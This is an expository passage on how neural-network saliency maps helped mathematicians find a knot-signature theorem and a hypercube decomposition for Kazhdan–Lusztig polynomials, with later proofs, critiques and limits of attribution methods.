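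Three numbers stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot. The meridian is a loop around the tube, and the longitude is a loop along it. If we unroll the surface flat, the longitude becomes a straight line of length λ, and the meridian becomes a slanted line that we can write as a complex number, μ = *a* + *bi*. The three numbers are λ, *a* and *b*.

Davies and colleagues retrained the network ten times, each time with new starting weights and a new split of the data, to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the scores. They then trained a network on the three numbers alone, and it did as well as the original.

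That second check also guards against a possible problem with scale. According to the paper, the team divided each feature by its variance. Unless "variance" is a mistake for "standard deviation", the scores depend on the units. Measuring a length in units ten times smaller would multiply its score by ten, even if the network learned the same relationship.

The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

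slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ*a*/(*a*² + *b*²)

Re means the real part. With λ = 8 and μ = 1 + *i*, the slope is 4. Geometrically, if we leave the meridian at a right angle and walk straight until we meet it again, we have travelled along the longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the slope. The signature was roughly half the slope, and a linear model using only the slope was also right 78% of the time.

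The formula also shows why absolute values were a sensible choice. Raising λ raises the slope when *a* is positive and lowers it when *a* is negative, so signed gradients could have cancelled.

### A conjecture that failed

The first conjecture was that some constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ satisfy

|2σ − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂

for every hyperbolic knot, where σ is the signature. Several large data sets supported it, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones drawn with 80 crossings. The mathematicians then set out to break it. They made about 36,000 knots by joining the ends of braids with repeating patterns, and found counterexamples.

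They repaired the conjecture with another invariant, the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest. The result is a theorem. There is a constant *c* such that

|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for every hyperbolic knot. Halving the radius makes the bound eight times looser. The team's data show that *c* must be at least 0.23392, and they think it reasonable to conjecture that it is at most 0.3.

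The injectivity radius was among the next most salient features, so the map also helped in correcting the conjecture. This radius is rarely very small, even for knots with a large volume, which may explain why millions of ordinary knots did not reveal the error. Testing a million more random knots would probably have increased confidence in the false conjecture.

### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

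In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021), a computer scientist at New York University, argued that the knot result needed no deep learning. He pointed out that the problem had about twelve inputs, only three of which mattered, and nearly three million examples. He thought conventional statistics or a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) would have suited it better than a network with 200,000 parameters. He also objected to the phrase "guiding intuition" because, in his view, the mathematicians used the network only to find which features seemed important and did the rest themselves.

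Davies and colleagues partly answer this criticism in the original paper. They concede that older methods could rediscover something like Euler's formula, but argue that their approach is for more complicated or nonlinear relationships. They also find it surprising that such a simple connection had gone unnoticed in a well-studied field.

A statistical method that considers several features together, such as the support vector machine or a set of decision trees, would very likely have found *a*, *b* and λ. Checking the invariants one at a time would have found only *a* if *a* is positive as often as negative and its sign is unrelated to λ and *b*, because then neither λ nor *b* correlates with the slope. So Davis is probably right that the network was replaceable. But the theorem doesn't depend on what kind of model suggested it, and Davis did not dispute its value as mathematics.

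He was more impressed by the team's second study, whose inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 nodes. He wrote that his point about other statistical methods did not apply to it.

### Permutations joined by swaps

The symmetric group *S_N* is the set of all orderings, or permutations, of *N* items, which we number from 0. Swapping two items is called a reflection. We draw an arrow from one permutation to another if a single swap turns the first into the second and leaves more pairs out of order. For example, 0123 → 1023 → 1203 → 1230 swaps 0 with 1, then with 2, then with 3.

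The Bruhat interval between two permutations consists of every permutation on the paths from one to the other. The interval from 0123 to 1230 contains eight permutations, connected like the corners of a cube.

Each pair of permutations that bounds an interval also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. These polynomials govern the building blocks of representation theory, the study of linear symmetry. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently conjectured that the interval's shape alone, without the names of the permutations and swaps, determines the polynomial. This is the combinatorial invariance conjecture. Building intuition for the conjecture is hard because the interesting intervals are so large.

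Davies and colleagues trained a graph network, which passes information along the arrows, to predict each coefficient of the polynomial from the unlabelled interval. According to Davis, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98% depending on the coefficient. When the team gave it a subgraph suggested by earlier research, its accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%.

### Which swaps were overrepresented

Intervals have different shapes and sizes, so their saliency maps can't be averaged node by node. The team first reduced each map to a salient subgraph:

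*S_G* = {*v* in *G* : |∂*L*/∂*x_v*| > *C*}

where *G* is the interval, *x_v* is the input at node *v*, and *C* is the 99th percentile of the attributions across the data set. Because all intervals share one cutoff, an interval with large gradients can keep many nodes while another keeps none. Results were similar for cutoffs between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles.

The next step resembles averaging over named segments. Every arrow between two salient nodes corresponds to a swap, so the researchers restored the names of the swaps and counted how often each type occurred. Simple reflections swap items with neighbouring numbers, such as 2 and 3. Extremal reflections swap the first or last item, 0 or *N* − 1, with another.

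They compared the frequencies with those in the whole data set. That includes the salient nodes themselves, but only about 1% of nodes pass the cutoff, so it barely weakens the contrast. They retrained the network ten times and compared the ten results with ten random samples of the same size from the data set:

| Type of swap | In the salient subgraphs | *t* | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Less common | 25.7 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
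| Extremal | More common | −13.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Other | More common | −3.2 | 0.01 |

The signs correspond to the data set's frequency minus the salient subgraphs' frequency. A *t* value is a difference divided by its standard error, so these figures show that the pattern is consistent between training runs but don't measure its size. The extremal surplus appeared for the coefficients of *q*³ and *q*⁴, the least understood of those the network predicted.

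The mathematicians had some reason to expect a difference for simple reflections, which play a special part in the definition of the polynomials, but they had no ready explanation for the extremal ones. The network couldn't have used the names, since the team hadn't supplied them and the unlabelled graph doesn't determine them.

### From extra edges to a theorem

The small cube illustrates what extremal swaps do. Four of its permutations start with 0: 0123, 0213, 0132 and 0231. If we drop the 0, they form an interval of permutations of three items. Every arrow that leaves this set moves the 0, so it is extremal.

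The extremal surplus led the team to a general version of this split. One part of the interval looks like an interval in *S*_{*N*−1}, and the other is a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) spanned by a set of extremal edges. They proved that every Bruhat interval in a symmetric group has a standard decomposition of this kind, and that a formula computes the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial from the two parts. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) gives the full mathematics.

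This doesn't prove combinatorial invariance, because we need the names of the swaps to find the standard decomposition. But an unlabelled interval can have other hypercube decompositions, which we can find from its shape alone. The team conjectured that the formula gives the right answer for all of them. They checked this on about 3 million intervals, covering every symmetric group up to *S*₇, and on more than 130,000 from *S*₈ and *S*₉. If the conjecture is true, combinatorial invariance follows for symmetric groups.

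### Where the conjecture stands

Mathematicians then made progress by several routes. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl Groups* (2025) proved combinatorial invariance for intervals in symmetric groups up to length 12, where length is the number of arrows in the longest path from bottom to top. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) dealt with one coefficient of the polynomials. Work on the hypercube route also continued, and *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) still called it very promising.

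OpenAI then announced a proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture by one of its internal models. *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) notes that the proof was part of a large collection OpenAI released in October 2026. *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (Libedinsky, 2026) describes it as covering the conjecture in full generality, meaning for all Coxeter groups, which include the symmetric groups. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the collection took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

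A proof that the shape determines the polynomial doesn't necessarily give a way to calculate the polynomial from the shape. According to Libedinsky, the problem of defining the polynomials directly from the interval's shape is still wide open. The hypercube conjecture would provide a recipe for symmetric groups, but it is a stronger claim than combinatorial invariance and so doesn't follow from it.

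Language models can now run much of the original procedure themselves. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that generates data, trains small models, interprets them, proposes conjectures and searches for counterexamples. The agent rediscovered invariance for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials up to length 12 and proved restrictions on how the conjecture could fail at length 13. Zeng and colleagues note that OpenAI's proof has since superseded that result.

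### What the mathematicians had that doctors lack

The experts in these studies went beyond approving a map by turning what it highlighted into exact statements. This let them find out that one of the statements was false.

It helped that the features had exact definitions. The mathematicians could put "the real part of the meridional translation" straight into a formula. A bright patch on a brain scan has no such exact meaning, even when the region has a name in an atlas.

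The mathematicians could also generate new data easily. Software can calculate the invariants of tens of thousands of new knots, and they could choose the knots most likely to disprove their conjecture. Medical researchers can't generate new patients with a chosen combination of anatomy and disease. They can edit scans or get them from another hospital, but edited scans may be unrealistic, and scans from elsewhere seldom include exactly the cases that would test the idea.

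Medical imaging has no equivalent of the third advantage, proof. A theorem covers every hyperbolic knot, including those nobody has examined, whereas a claim about patients always rests on a sample, and a new scanner or a different population can overturn it. A computer can even check a proof written in a suitable formal language. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with complete proofs in one such language, Lean.

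### Why the theorem doesn't vindicate the map

The knot theorem is about knots, and its truth doesn't depend on the network, so we need evidence about the network to show that the saliency map was faithful.

The proof doesn't show that the saliency map was faithful to the original network. That network could have ignored λ, *a* and *b* and predicted the signature from other invariants that carried the same information. An unfaithful map could still have highlighted the three numbers, perhaps because of their scale, and the mathematicians would have found the same slope and proved the same theorem. Retraining on the three numbers doesn't rule this out, because it tested a new network.

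The success makes it unlikely that the map was arbitrary. There are 220 ways to choose three features from twelve, so a random choice had less than a 0.5% chance of picking these three. But a map that isn't arbitrary may still reflect the data instead of the network.

A more direct test of the knot network would be to shuffle the three numbers together between the test knots, leaving the other invariants in place. If the network relies on these three numbers, its accuracy should fall from 78% towards the baseline. Like deletion, this test needs a control, such as shuffling other sets of three features.

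The graph network needs a different control, such as salient subgraphs from untrained networks. Even with random weights, well-connected nodes might have larger gradients because they pass information to more of the graph. If extremal swaps are more common among such nodes, the salient subgraphs would contain a disproportionate number of them even without training. Comparing the subgraphs with those from untrained networks could reveal this effect, which a comparison with random samples of the data set can't detect.

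Zeng and colleagues include comparisons with untrained networks among their system's checks. Another of their controls, from a study of a different problem, shows why such comparisons matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and predictions from those features were no better than predictions from random combinations of the same activity (AUC 0.9854 versus 0.9855).
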